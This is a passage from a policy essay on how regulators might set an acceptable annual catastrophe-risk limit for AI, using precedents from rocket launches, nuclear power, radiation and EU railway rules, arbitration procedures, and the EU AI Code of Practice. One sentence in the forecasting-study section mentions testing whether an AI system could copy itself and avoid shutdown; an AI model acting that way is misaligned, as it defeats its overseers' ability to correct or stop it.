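The council published the full range, from 0.000002 to 10, a factor of 5 million. It reported that the values cluster around 0.0011 and adopted a limit of 0.001. This limit is stricter than every entry except the nuclear one, which the council had called very conservative because it protects large numbers of people from invisible radiation. The median of the six values lies between 0.0016 and 0.006, so the council could have defended a limit a few times higher.

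The limits are said to cluster around a value that is simply the Dutch limit. The other three middle entries are 1.5 to 6 times higher. That is close agreement for this subject, but readers who saw only the word "cluster" would expect a tighter group. The two extremes also measure different things from the rest. For example, the cancer figure counts cases across the whole American population rather than deaths around one site.

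The council also compared rockets with aircraft. When Congress authorised a missile range in 1949, a House report said that missiles would be "no more dangerous than conventional airplanes flying overhead". The supplement turns that assurance into a number.

1. People who live within five miles of one of America's hundred busiest airports have about a 3 × 10⁻⁸ chance a year of being killed on the ground by a crashing aircraft.
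2. Crashes cause roughly three casualties on the ground for each death, so the yearly chance of becoming a casualty is about 10⁻⁷.
3. A large launch typically puts about 300,000 people at risk, and 300,000 × 10⁻⁷ is 0.03 casualties a year.
4. Calculations of launch risk could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so the council divided by ten, which gives 0.003 a year.
5. Spread over 30 missions a year, that is 10⁻⁴ casualties per mission.

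Different choices at several of these steps would have changed the limit. The two main launch sites had recently averaged about 15 launches a year, and dividing by 15 would have doubled the limit for each mission. Leaving out the margin for error would have made it ten times looser. The council chose the cautious option both times and published enough detail for anyone to redo the calculation. The choice of airport also matters. Other estimates in the supplement put the yearly risk from military aircraft at 0.004 to 0.2 casualties, depending on which of five air bases the analysts studied.

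However, the council knew the limit when it made these choices. The figure of 0.001 deaths a year was already in earlier editions, and the chapter's stated purpose is to establish that the limits are reasonable. Analysts who know which number they have to reach can choose margins and launch rates that produce it, without intending to mislead. The supplement is good evidence that officials can collect many precedents, convert them and print the range, but it is no evidence that they would have reached the same limit if they had started from the precedents.

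The supplement does contain something close to an inclusion rule. The council regards an activity as comparable if the government regulates or controls it, the United States has a vital interest in it, and it imposes an involuntary risk of serious injury on the public. Civil aviation meets all three conditions. The supplement also compares launches with lawn mowers, refrigerators and the Battle of Britain, but those comparisons belong to a separate argument based on accident statistics, and the council warns that society did not necessarily find all of those risks acceptable. Even so, readers can't learn what the public will tolerate in peacetime from the fact that the Battle of Britain was far more dangerous than a rocket launch.

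Some of the precedents were also copied from one another. In 1999 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limited the debris risk from a commercial launch to 30 expected casualties per million launches. The figure came from guidance the Air Force used at its own ranges, and the supplement cites the FAA's rule in support of the ranges' limit. The council also seems to have copied the FAA. For planned releases of debris at sea, the council's 2020 edition called for hazard areas with a 99% chance of containing the dangerous pieces. The 2023 edition uses 97%, the figure in an FAA regulation.

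### Ways to combine the limits

After the whole table of converted limits is published, someone still has to decide how much risk to accept, and they may want a single summary value. The common ways of summarizing the five limits, from the nuclear goal to HSE with α = 2, lead to very different conclusions about an AI risk of 10⁻⁹ a year.

| Summary of the five limits | Result, per year | An AI risk of 10⁻⁹ |
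|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 4 × 10⁻³ | passes |
| Ordinary average | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | passes |
| Geometric mean | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | passes |
| Median | 10⁻¹⁰ | fails |
| Interquartile range | 5 × 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁸ | falls inside |
| Strictest | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | fails |

The ordinary average is useless here because the other four limits hardly affect it, leaving it at about one-fifth of the nuclear goal. The geometric mean, which averages the exponents, gives each limit some influence. But removing the nuclear goal lowers it from 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ to 4 × 10⁻¹¹, which reverses the verdict.

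No regulator has adopted the strictest limit on this list, which combines HSE's number with the Dutch rule. A protocol that always takes the strictest value would base its limit on the least plausible conversion on the list.

American tax rules include a method for ignoring extremes. Companies that operate in several countries can shift profits by overcharging their own subsidiaries, so the tax authority compares those internal prices with prices in similar deals between independent firms. When the comparisons are imperfect, it ordinarily accepts any price within the interquartile range, the middle half of the results, and ordinarily moves a price outside it to the median. Applied to the five limits, this method discards the nuclear goal and HSE's limit with α = 2 without anyone having to argue against either. It works better in tax, where the deals being compared are meant to be of broadly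 the same kind. The five official limits cover quite different hazards, so the middle three aren't more relevant to AI just because of their position.

Leaving out one precedent at a time shows which of them the result depends on. Without the nuclear goal, the range falls from almost ten orders of magnitude to about four. Without either version of HSE's limit, it is still almost nine. Leaving out the launch limit or the radiation limit changes the median but not the range. Without the radiation limit, the median rises to 10⁻⁹ (taking the midpoint of the middle two exponents), which equals the AI estimate in the example, so a developer that reported only the median would have a strong reason to look for flaws in the radiation precedent.

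### What copying does to an average

Averages and middle ranges count every entry equally, even when regulators have copied one another and the extra entries add no information. Like the council, the FAA, NASA, the Defense Department and the Australian government use a limit of 10⁻⁴ expected casualties for launches or for debris that falls from orbit. If a developer lists each one separately, the list grows from five entries to nine, and the launch limit accounts for five of them.

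The geometric mean then falls from 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so an AI risk of 10⁻⁹ changes from a pass to a fail. The interquartile range shrinks from a factor of 2,000 to a single value, 10⁻¹⁰. The list now looks like a consensus, although the developer has learned almost nothing new about what society accepts. Someone who wanted a looser limit could do the opposite by entering HSE's limit once for each country that had borrowed it.

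A protocol can reduce this problem by tracing where each limit came from and counting each group of copied limits once. Deciding which limits are copies takes judgement. The Australian government, for instance, commissioned its own study of aviation risk before it regulated launches, so its limit is at least partly independent even though the number is the same. The developer could publish the result with every limit counted separately and again with each group counted once, so readers can see whether it changes.

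### Running every defensible analysis

Another approach is to vary the disputed choices and report all the results, as some statisticians do when a dataset can be analysed in many reasonable ways. Three choices caused most of the problems above: whether to include the nuclear goal, whether to use α = 1 or α = 2 for HSE's limit, and whether to apply the test ranges' penalty for large accidents. Each has two options, so there are eight analyses, each of which counts HSE's limit only once.

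| HSE's limit | Launch limit | Median with the nuclear goal | Median without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | no penalty | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| α = 1 | N^1.5 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻¹² |
| α = 2 | no penalty | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5 × 10⁻¹² |
| α = 2 | N^1.5 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹² | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |

The eight medians differ by a factor of 2,000, far less than the factor of 8 billion between the loosest and strictest single limits. An AI risk of 10⁻⁹ a year exactly meets one median and exceeds the other seven. That is more useful to a panel than knowing only that the estimate lies within a range of ten orders of magnitude. A developer that wants to release the model has to defend the one combination of choices under which it passes.

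The eight results can't be treated as votes, however, because the proportion that pass depends on which choices are listed. Adding a fourth choice, such as whether to use the ranges' yearly limits, or splitting α into finer steps would change that proportion. Whoever lists the choices can influence the count, much as they could by selecting precedents, so a protocol also has to fix the list of choices before the developer has an estimate.

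### Whether the precedents apply to AI

These methods measure how much the precedents differ once they are in the same unit, but they cannot show that any precedent applies to AI. Four limits of 10⁻¹⁰ might all be wrong for AI, and adding a fifth from another branch of engineering would not help.

Alongside the launch limit, for example, the council expects ranges to try to contain the hazard completely, and a range commander may accept a calculated risk only when a mission can't go ahead under full containment. Ranges warn ships and aircraft to stay out of the danger area, and they can destroy a rocket that goes off course. If the public tolerates 10⁻⁴ expected casualties, it does so with those precautions in place. A developer that uses the same limit would have to show that it has equivalent precautions for a model that millions of people are already using.

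The council's three conditions for a comparable activity (government control, national importance and involuntary risk) don't address this problem. They describe aviation, chemical plants and nuclear power equally well, and many people would say they describe advanced AI. But they don't cover how large the worst accident could be, or whether anyone has enough experience of past failures to estimate its probability. Rockets and aircraft are similar in both respects, since wreckage from either falls on a limited area and engineers have decades of crashes to study.

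## Letting opposing parties choose the precedents

No calculation can show that a risk limit for rockets or chemical plants suits AI, so people have to argue about it. A developer that argues alone has a strong incentive to keep the lenient precedents, so adversarial selection gives a critic an equal say in choosing them.

Suppose a regulator wants to set a limit on the yearly probability that AI kills everyone. A developer and a critic each nominate three precedents, all from Kent's discussion of the collider.

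| Nominated by | Precedent | Limit per year |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | outer limit in UK radiation policy, applied to each person | 10⁻⁵ |
| Developer | Compton's reported limit, treated as yearly | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Developer | lower limit in UK radiation policy, applied to each person | 10⁻⁶ |
| Critic | asteroid test | 10⁻⁹ |
| Critic | lower radiation limit, scaled up to everyone alive | 10⁻¹⁵ |
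| Critic | the same, counting future people | 10⁻²² |

Four of the six precedents come from the same radiation policy. The two sides disagree more about how to apply an industry's rules than about which industry to copy, so any useful procedure has to let them challenge how precedents are converted into limits for AI, as well as the choice of precedents.

### Nominating and striking

Both sides publish their lists at the same time. Each then removes a fixed number of the other's nominations, much as American trial lawyers can remove some potential jurors without giving a reason. The remaining precedents form the spread.

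With one strike each, the critic removes 10⁻⁵ and the developer removes 10⁻²². The remaining limits span a factor of 3 billion, from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁵. With two strikes each, only 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹ remain, which differ by a factor of 1,000.

Strikes remove outliers well, but they don't reward moderation. When a side nominates three precedents and its opponent strikes two, the one left is the one the opponent minds least. A developer that expects this will drop its most moderate precedent and nominate three equally lenient ones, perhaps from regulators that copied each other, because one of them is certain to survive. Each side will also strike whatever hurts it most, which may be the precedent that fits AI best.

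In another version, both sides strike precedents from a shared list, as employers and unions often do with names when choosing an arbitrator. If a neutral body lists seven precedents and each side removes three, the developer will remove the three strictest and the critic the three most lenient, which leaves the median. Neither side can gain by nominating extreme precedents, but whoever compiles the list largely decides the result.

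### Choosing one complete set

Arbitrators settle many American pay disputes between public employers and unions. In conventional arbitration, as the economist David Bloom explains, the arbitrator decides what settlement would be fair in their best judgement. In final-offer arbitration, each side submits a single offer and the arbitrator must choose one without changing it.

For AI, each side would submit a complete set of precedents, along with the unit, the severity scaling rule and the method of combining the results, so that each submission produces one limit. A neutral panel would adopt one submission whole, so it could not pair the developer's precedents with the critic's scaling rule.

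Critics of conventional arbitration suspect arbitrators of splitting the difference, which would reward whoever makes the more extreme demand. In the example, the ordinary midpoint between the loosest and strictest limits is 5 × 10⁻⁶, half the developer's most lenient figure, and the critic's figure has almost no effect on it. Averaging the exponents instead gives 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, but the critic could exploit this method. Assuming 10⁵⁴ future people, the highest number AI Impacts cites, would lower the critic's figure from 10⁻²² to 10⁻⁵⁹ and the midpoint to 10⁻³².

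Forcing the panel to choose one side's offer removes that incentive. Suppose each side's offer is the median of its three precedents, which is 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the developer and 10⁻¹⁵ for the critic. The panel privately thinks 10⁻⁹ is about right and picks whichever offer is closer in orders of magnitude. The developer's offer is 3,000 times too lenient and the critic's is a million times too strict, so the developer wins. The critic would have won with 10⁻¹², which is only 1,000 times too strict.

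| Procedure | Limit per year | An AI risk of 10⁻⁷ a year |
|---|---|---|
| One strike each | 10⁻¹⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | falls inside |
| Two strikes each | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶ | falls inside |
| Forced choice | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | passes by a factor of 30 |
| Ordinary midpoint | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | passes by a factor of 50 |
| Midpoint of the exponents | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | fails by a factor of 3 million |

### Does a forced choice moderate the offers?

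In practice neither side knows which exponent the panel prefers, and a simple model shows why this matters. Suppose both sides believe the panel's preferred exponent is normally distributed around −9 with standard deviation σ. Each side wants to move the average exponent in its own direction.

If a side makes its offer slightly more extreme, it gains that extra step in the half of cases it wins. It also wins less often, and each lost case costs it the whole gap between the two offers. The chance of winning falls by half the height of the curve at its centre for each unit of movement. The gain and the loss balance when the gap equals 1 divided by that height, which for a bell curve is

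gap = σ√(2π) ≈ 2.5σ

If the panel's view has about a two-in-three chance of lying within a factor of 100 of 10⁻⁹, then σ is 2 and the offers are five orders of magnitude apart, at about 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 3 × 10⁻¹². If the two sides can predict the panel's view to within a factor of about three, σ is 0.5 and the offers differ by a factor of only 18. Pay arbitrators leave a record of past awards that both sides can study. A new panel on AI would have no record, so the offers in its first cases would probably be far apart.

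Overconfidence makes this worse. *The Chilling Effect Of Optimism* finds, in a theoretical analysis, that final offers move further apart when the parties are optimistic about what the arbitrator will favour. Developers and their critics both tend to think reasonable people agree with them.

Experiments have mostly measured whether bargainers reach agreement without the arbitrator, which is only indirect evidence of moderation. In *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems*, Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues (1990) found that final-offer arbitration produced at least as many disputes as conventional arbitration, "contrary to conventional wisdom". In the published version of the experiment, Farber, Currie and colleagues (1992) explain that they drew the arbitrator's idea of a fair award from the same distribution under each system, so differences in uncertainty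 about that idea can't explain the result. Disputes were also less common when they cost the bargainers more.

Kritikos, in *The impact of compulsory arbitration on bargaining behavior*, found the opposite. With no arbitration, about 10% of negotiations ended in dispute and fewer than half in an equal split. Conventional arbitration raised disputes to one in three. Final-offer arbitration raised them only slightly and doubled equal splits to 80%. But people choosing between a refinery and an asteroid as a precedent have no obvious fair answer like an equal split of money.

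A party's high win rate does not by itself show that a panel is biased. In New Jersey, where the law requires arbitration of unresolved pay disputes between police unions and their employers, unions won a high proportion of final-offer cases. Ashenfelter and Bloom concluded in *Models of Arbitrator Behavior* that the arbitrators were impartial and applied the same standards as in conventional arbitration. If so, the unions presumably won because their offers were closer to what arbitrators already considered fair. Likewise, a developer that won eight out of ten cases before an AI panel might have a friendly panel or might have made more moderate offers.

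### A safety team and a challenge team

In 2000, Kent proposed a different division of labour for assessing collider risks, in which one team makes the case for safety and the other must look for flaws in it. Kent understood that analysts of large disasters often work this way, and credited the idea to the Italian physicist Francesco Calogero.

*Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?* (Calogero, 2001) describes a debate between two teams. A "blue team" tries to assess the experiment objectively, while a "red team" makes a genuine effort to prove that it is dangerous. The blue team may answer that the red team's conclusion depends on too many far-fetched assumptions, and the debate informs whoever has to decide. Calogero thought that the existing collider studies were all blue-team work, done in good faith by competent experts who were sometimes too conscious of public relations.

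Kent wrote one of his papers as a contribution from the challenge team. Both groups of physicists had said that a positively charged strangelet would be harmless because it would repel ordinary nuclei. Kent pointed out that gravitational pressure inside the Sun would overcome this repulsion. Spacecraft sometimes fly towards the Sun, and laboratories reuse old detector parts in them, so contaminated material would need careful handling. He thought the danger small, but a team trying to confirm that the experiment was safe had little reason to consider how its old parts might be reused.

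Kent tested the risk bounds and deliberately did not address how much risk was acceptable. A challenge team for precedents would have to test the risk tolerance instead. For example, it could object to a per-person risk limit that allows thousands of deaths a year worldwide, or ask what precautions underlie a limit borrowed from rocket launches.

Unlike a forced choice, which rewards guessing what the panel will like, this procedure rewards finding errors, but it doesn't produce a number. The decision-maker receives a list of answered and unanswered objections, and some will always remain unanswered because the challengers' job is to object. Setting a deadline and asking the challengers to rank their objections would make the list easier to use.

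### Disclosing the strongest precedent against oneself

American lawyers must generally tell a court about any legal authority that governs the case and directly contradicts their client's position, if they know of it and the other side has not mentioned it. They may then argue that it doesn't apply. Under a similar rule, a developer could choose its own precedents but would have to publish the strongest one against it and explain why it preferred the others.

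In the example, a developer that applied the lower radiation limit to each person would have to disclose that Kent scaled the same limit to 10⁻¹⁵. The developer could reply that regulators wrote the limit to protect individuals and never adopted his scaling. Readers would then see that the choice of method changes the limit by a factor of a billion.

Court hierarchies determine which rulings a judge must follow, but no precedent is binding for AI. The developer could therefore disclose a weak opposing precedent, such as the limit that counts 10¹⁷ future people, and then dismiss it. A clearer duty would be to disclose the strictest limit that satisfies the protocol's inclusion rule. The lawyers' duty also covers only the rulings they know about. Copying that duty would reward developers for not looking for opposing precedents, so the protocol would need to require a search.

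Disclosure is the easiest of these procedures to set up because it doesn't need an organised opponent. But lawyers usually face an opponent who can expose an omission and a judge who can punish it. American companies that had to publish their pay comparisons faced no such check, and the bias in their choices did not shrink. A developer's disclosures would be more credible if a critic could add a stricter precedent that the developer had left out.

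### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The procedures above assume that the two sides may never agree, and an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that this is realistic. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting events) and two experts in relevant fields. The 11 concerned participants were all such experts.

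The sceptics and the concerned participants spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, forecasting and debating online and by video. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The higher estimate was 250 times the lower one at the start and about 170 times at the end.

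Even that movement overstates the effect of the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the deadlock, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

The researchers also asked which events before 2030 would change people's minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. By the participants' own forecasts, learning the answer would narrow a typical gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Much of the disagreement came from deeper assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, while the concerned group reasoned that the arrival of a more intelligent species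 has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

The participants argued about the size of the risk, and their task was to understand their disagreement. They were not asked to agree on a limit, but they might find that easier than agreeing on the risk. Some sceptics considered even their own estimates worryingly high, and one saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that most of humanity would die. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the sceptics' final estimate of 0.12% is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ a year, slightly above the most lenient of the six precedents in the example. The concerned group's 20% is about 2.9 × 10⁻³ a year. Both estimates exceed all six precedents, so the choice among them would hardly matter for these two groups.

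Researchers in other fields have had similar experiences. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed 29 scholars from 13 projects in which scientific opponents had designed studies together. The scholars rarely abandoned their theories, but they often understood the problem better afterward. One team discovered that a single analytical decision partly explained why its results contradicted the existing model. Opponents who compare precedents could make a similar discovery about a severity scaling rule. Most participants found these projects harder than ordinary research but thought the work was better. However, the sample is biased in the method's favor because nobody who had abandoned a project partway through answered the survey.

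### Money and information

A developer can pay economists, lawyers and engineers to build its set of precedents, while its critic may be a small charity. Expert help seems to matter even when an arbitrator simply has to pick one side's offer. *Strategic Bargaining Behavior, Self-Serving Biases, and the Role of Expert Agents* covers 18 years of such final-offer arbitration over police and firefighter pay in New Jersey, and finds that the parties constructed and presented their offers less successfully without expert agents. A regulator could pay the critic from a fund that developers contribute to but don't control.

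Information is harder to equalise. Suppose the developer already knows that its own risk estimate is about 10⁻⁷ a year. It can then offer a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 3 × 10⁻⁶. The lower limit still permits release, looks moderate, and easily beats the critic's 10⁻¹⁵. A critic who also knew the estimate could offer 10⁻⁸, win, and block the release. Giving both sides the estimate would make the contest fairer, but they would then choose precedents to reach a known result. It is better for both sides to submit their sets of precedents before anyone has made the estimate.

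### Opponents who want the same thing

Parties given opposing roles may still want the same outcome. A rival developer may criticise a competitor's current model but will want a lenient limit for its own next one. If Khlaaf and Myers West are right that AI companies and AI safety organisations both use talk of extinction to weaken safety standards, a company and an extinction-focused charity could both leave out the industrial limits that protect people from ordinary accidents.

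The collider dispute raised the same worry. The American judge Richard Posner suspected that the committee reviewing RHIC had strong motives to see the experiment go ahead. In *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, the physicist Joseph Kapusta replies that most physicists would have trusted the committee. As far as he knew, its two experimentalists had never worked on the same experiment, its two theorists had never written a paper together, and physicists enjoy attacking each other's calculations. This is a good defence against the charge that friends approved each other's work, but it doesn't answer Posner, because physicists who attack each other's calculations can still all want the experiment to run.

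Kapusta accepted that two opposing camps make sense to lawyers and the public, but he also noted that a side that argues badly in court can lose even when it is right.

A regulator can reduce these problems by choosing critics who would be worse off under a lenient limit and by making every party disclose its funding. It can also admit a third party, which is easy when parties nominate and strike precedents. A final-offer panel can't add a precedent that both sides omitted, so under that procedure the third party would have to submit a complete set of its own.

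### People who take no part

An AI catastrophe could kill people in every country, and few of them will have a representative when the acceptable risk is decided. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, complained that scientists were deciding acceptable risk by personal criteria that might not match general opinion or the views of risk experts. A panel of randomly chosen citizens could hear both sides and then judge between their two sets of precedents. It would represent the public better than a panel of engineers, although citizens of one country would still be deciding for everyone else.

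Future people can't take part in choosing the precedents. In the example, the developer's first strike removes the only precedent that counts them. Protecting one nomination from strikes would keep their interests in the spread. Someone would still have to speak for them, and no client could correct that person for exaggerating their number.

### Who appoints the panel

A forced choice gives the panel less freedom than an ordinary arbitrator has, but it makes it matter more who is on the panel. If the developer offers 3 × 10⁻⁶ and the critic offers 10⁻¹⁵, a panel that thinks 10⁻¹⁰ is right will choose the developer's set, and one that thinks 10⁻¹¹ is right will choose the critic's. A tenfold difference between two reasonable panels changes the limit by a factor of 3 billion.

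Posner wanted Congress to consider creating a federal board that could forbid research posing an undue risk to human survival. A permanent board would build up a record of decisions that both sides could learn from, which should bring their offers closer together. But developers could also lobby the same board for years. Temporary panels are harder to capture, though their decisions are also harder to predict.

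Each party can choose one panel member, and those two can choose a third. The first two members' votes tend to cancel out, so the third member decides the case. A larger panel drawn by lot depends less on any one person. The regulator would have to fix the pool of candidates before either side submitted its set of precedents, because someone who had read the sets could predict which candidates would favour which side.

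## What regulators could require

A developer can ignore any safeguard described so far unless the law requires it. Railway law is a useful model because it already limits which comparisons a company may use to show that something is safe. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), amended in 2015, requires a company that makes a significant change to a railway to show that the risk is acceptable. The company can do this by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the new system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk and comparing it with a limit.

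### The railway test for a fair comparison

The regulation calls the similar system a reference system and sets four conditions for using one.

1. It has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval in the country concerned.
2. It has similar functions and interfaces to the new system.
3. It operates under similar conditions.
4. Its physical environment is similar.

A signalling system with a good record on a quiet branch line would be a doubtful reference for one on a busy main line. If the new system differs from its reference, the company must show that the new system is at least as safe or find further safety measures. An independent assessment body then checks how the company applied the process and what it concluded.

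A reference system is used to show that a similar machine is safe enough, but a precedent for AI shows only how much risk people accept. The first condition still carries over easily, so a precedent would count only if a public body knowingly accepted the risk and would accept it again today. The other three need reworking because no refinery has functions similar to a language model's. A regulator could adapt all four as follows.

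| Railway condition | Possible version for AI precedents | A precedent that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Proven in use and still approvable | A public body knowingly accepted the risk and would do so today | Compton's limit |
| Similar functions and interfaces | The worst accident is of similar size and reach | a refinery hazard |
| Similar operating conditions | Operators take equivalent precautions | the rocket launch limit, if nobody can recall the AI model |
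| Similar environment | The people at risk have a similar say | NASA's limit for astronauts |

Applied strictly, the second row would exclude almost everything, because regulators have rarely approved an activity whose worst accident could kill people worldwide. Regulators could avoid this by adapting the railway rule on differences, which would let a developer use an imperfect precedent if it listed each difference from AI and either tightened the limit or explained why it had not.

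Other railway provisions would also help. For example, when a company decides whether a change is significant enough to need the full process, it must consider recent changes that it judged too small to matter. A similar rule for AI would address small increases in risk that add up from one model to the next.

The regulation also restricts how people may use its numbers. If the failure of a technical system could directly cause an accident with multiple deaths, the company need not reduce the risk further once it has shown that the failure happens at most once in a billion operating hours. But nobody may use that figure as a target for a whole national railway or for designing purely mechanical equipment. An AI developer that borrowed it would be ignoring these limits. For a model that runs all year, one in a billion per hour is about 9 in a million per year, roughly 90,000 times looser than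 the rocket launch limit for an event that kills a million people.

When a railway company relies on an explicit risk estimate, it must take the limit from EU law or from national rules that a government has notified. The results must also be stable enough that minor changes in the assumptions don't lead to significantly different requirements. The AI calculations in earlier sections would fail that test, because HSE's limit, converted to a million deaths, changes by a factor of 20,000 depending on whether α is 1 or 2.

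The regulation still leaves companies a lot of freedom. The company chooses which of the three methods to use, and the assessment body may not impose a different one. The company also usually appoints the assessment body, which can be a qualified unit within the company, and may reject its conclusions if it records its reasons. The company doesn't have to name the reference systems it considered and dropped. If several systems meet the four conditions, it can pick the most lenient, so the conditions limit cherry-picking but don't prevent it.

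### What the EU asks of AI developers

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice to help providers meet those duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the Code's safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. Those providers can ignore the Code if they show compliance in another suitable way, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

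Measure 4.1 of the final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers risk tolerance. It requires providers to "describe and justify" how they will decide whether the risks from a model are acceptable. For each risk, they must set measurable tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities". For example, the lowest tier for biological weapons might cover models that give a novice useful advice, and the highest might cover models that can guide a novice through the whole process. Providers may add estimates of the risk itself but don't have to.

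The provider must always set tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must then justify how its use of the tiers keeps each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. It must include a safety margin for problems such as tests that fail to reveal a model's full abilities. Under Measure 4.2, the provider may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable.

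The Code does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Providers must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but a word such as "moderate" can be enough. A provider can therefore follow Measure 4.1 without stating a probability that an outsider could compare with the risk from a refinery or a reactor.

One requirement in the measure could even encourage providers to write rules after the fact. Each set of tiers must include at least one that the model has not reached, which helps a provider plan for more capable models. But when a model reaches the top tier, the provider has to write a higher one, and by then its staff know how the model performed.

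### Comparing a new model with an old one

The Code does regulate one kind of comparison. A provider can avoid some duties if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which the Code calls a safe reference model. For example, the provider does not have to give outside evaluators free access to the new model after release or publish a summary of its safety report.

The reference model must meet three conditions. First, it must either have been on the market before the Code appeared or have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and been reported to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Second, the provider must know enough about how the model works. Under the Code, providers are assumed to know this about their own models. Third, there must be no other reason to think the model's risks unacceptable. Broadly, the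 new model may then score no higher than the reference model on relevant capability tests, apart from minor differences, and the provider must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm.

These conditions resemble the railway ones but are weaker in one respect. A railway reference system must still qualify for approval today, whereas an AI model released before July 2025 meets the first condition simply because it was on the market, whether or not a regulator judged it safe.

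The conditions would stop a provider from comparing a powerful new model with an unrelated one that happens to look dangerous, but they don't cover comparisons with other industries. If a provider justified its tiers by pointing to NASA's 1 in 270, three parts of the Code might expose the choice. Providers must include the justification under Measure 4.1 in their safety framework, which the AI Office can read in full. In the report on each model, they must give detailed reasons why its risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which those reasons would fail. They must also keep track of "key decisions" in their risk assessment and show them to the AI Office on request.

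An official who noticed that a provider had cited only one precedent could use any of these to ask for others. But the Code does not require providers to list the precedents they rejected, so somebody has to notice the omission. Members of the public are less likely to notice, because they get only a summary, published only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The provider can first remove sensitive commercial information from the summary.

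### What the Commission can enforce

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models before release, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). In July, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, but, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), it did not change the date these powers took effect.

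The Commission has begun to use its powers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

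The Commission uses these powers to enforce the AI Act, which sets no maximum probability of catastrophe. It can demand the reasoning behind a provider's risk tolerance and act if the provider has not properly assessed or reduced its risks. Fining a company merely for choosing a lenient precedent would be much harder, because no rule defines which precedents are fair.

The AI Office also has few people to check the reasoning. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit.

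### American states and the White House accord

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) mainly requires developers to publish information. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they define and assess the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. If a developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law defines a catastrophic incident as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, but it sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be. Developers must describe how they use outside assessors but need not undergo an independent audit. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million, far less than the EU's maximum fine.

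New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish information about their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state. A new office in the financial regulator will oversee them. The law leaves developers to decide how much catastrophe risk is tolerable.

The White House accord of September 2026 goes further on audits, but nobody can enforce it in court. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Associated Press reported it under the headline *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own controls would also have no reason to object if those controls rest on a lenient precedent.

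### Three draft requirements

A regulator that wanted to limit cherry-picking could choose among three rules of increasing strength.

1. A developer that declares a catastrophe risk acceptable must publish every precedent it considered, the limit each one implies in a common unit, and its reason for rejecting any of them. The list must include the strictest precedent that satisfies the developer's own inclusion rule.
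2. Before it makes any estimate of the risk from a new model, the developer must lodge a dated protocol with the regulator, fixing the precedents, conversions and decision rule. It may change the protocol later only if it reports the result under both versions.
3. The developer must use a list of precedents and conversions that the regulator has published. It may add precedents and argue for a different conversion, but it must always report the result under the official list.

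A developer might estimate a 10⁻⁹ yearly probability that its models will kill a million people, and cite the American nuclear safety goal, which allows 4 × 10⁻³ when applied to everyone in the world. Under the first rule, it could still cite that goal, but it would also have to publish the launch limit of 10⁻¹⁰, which its models exceed by a factor of ten. Under the second rule, it would have had to choose the nuclear goal without knowing whether it needed such a lenient limit. Under the third rule, the regulator could have left the goal off the list.

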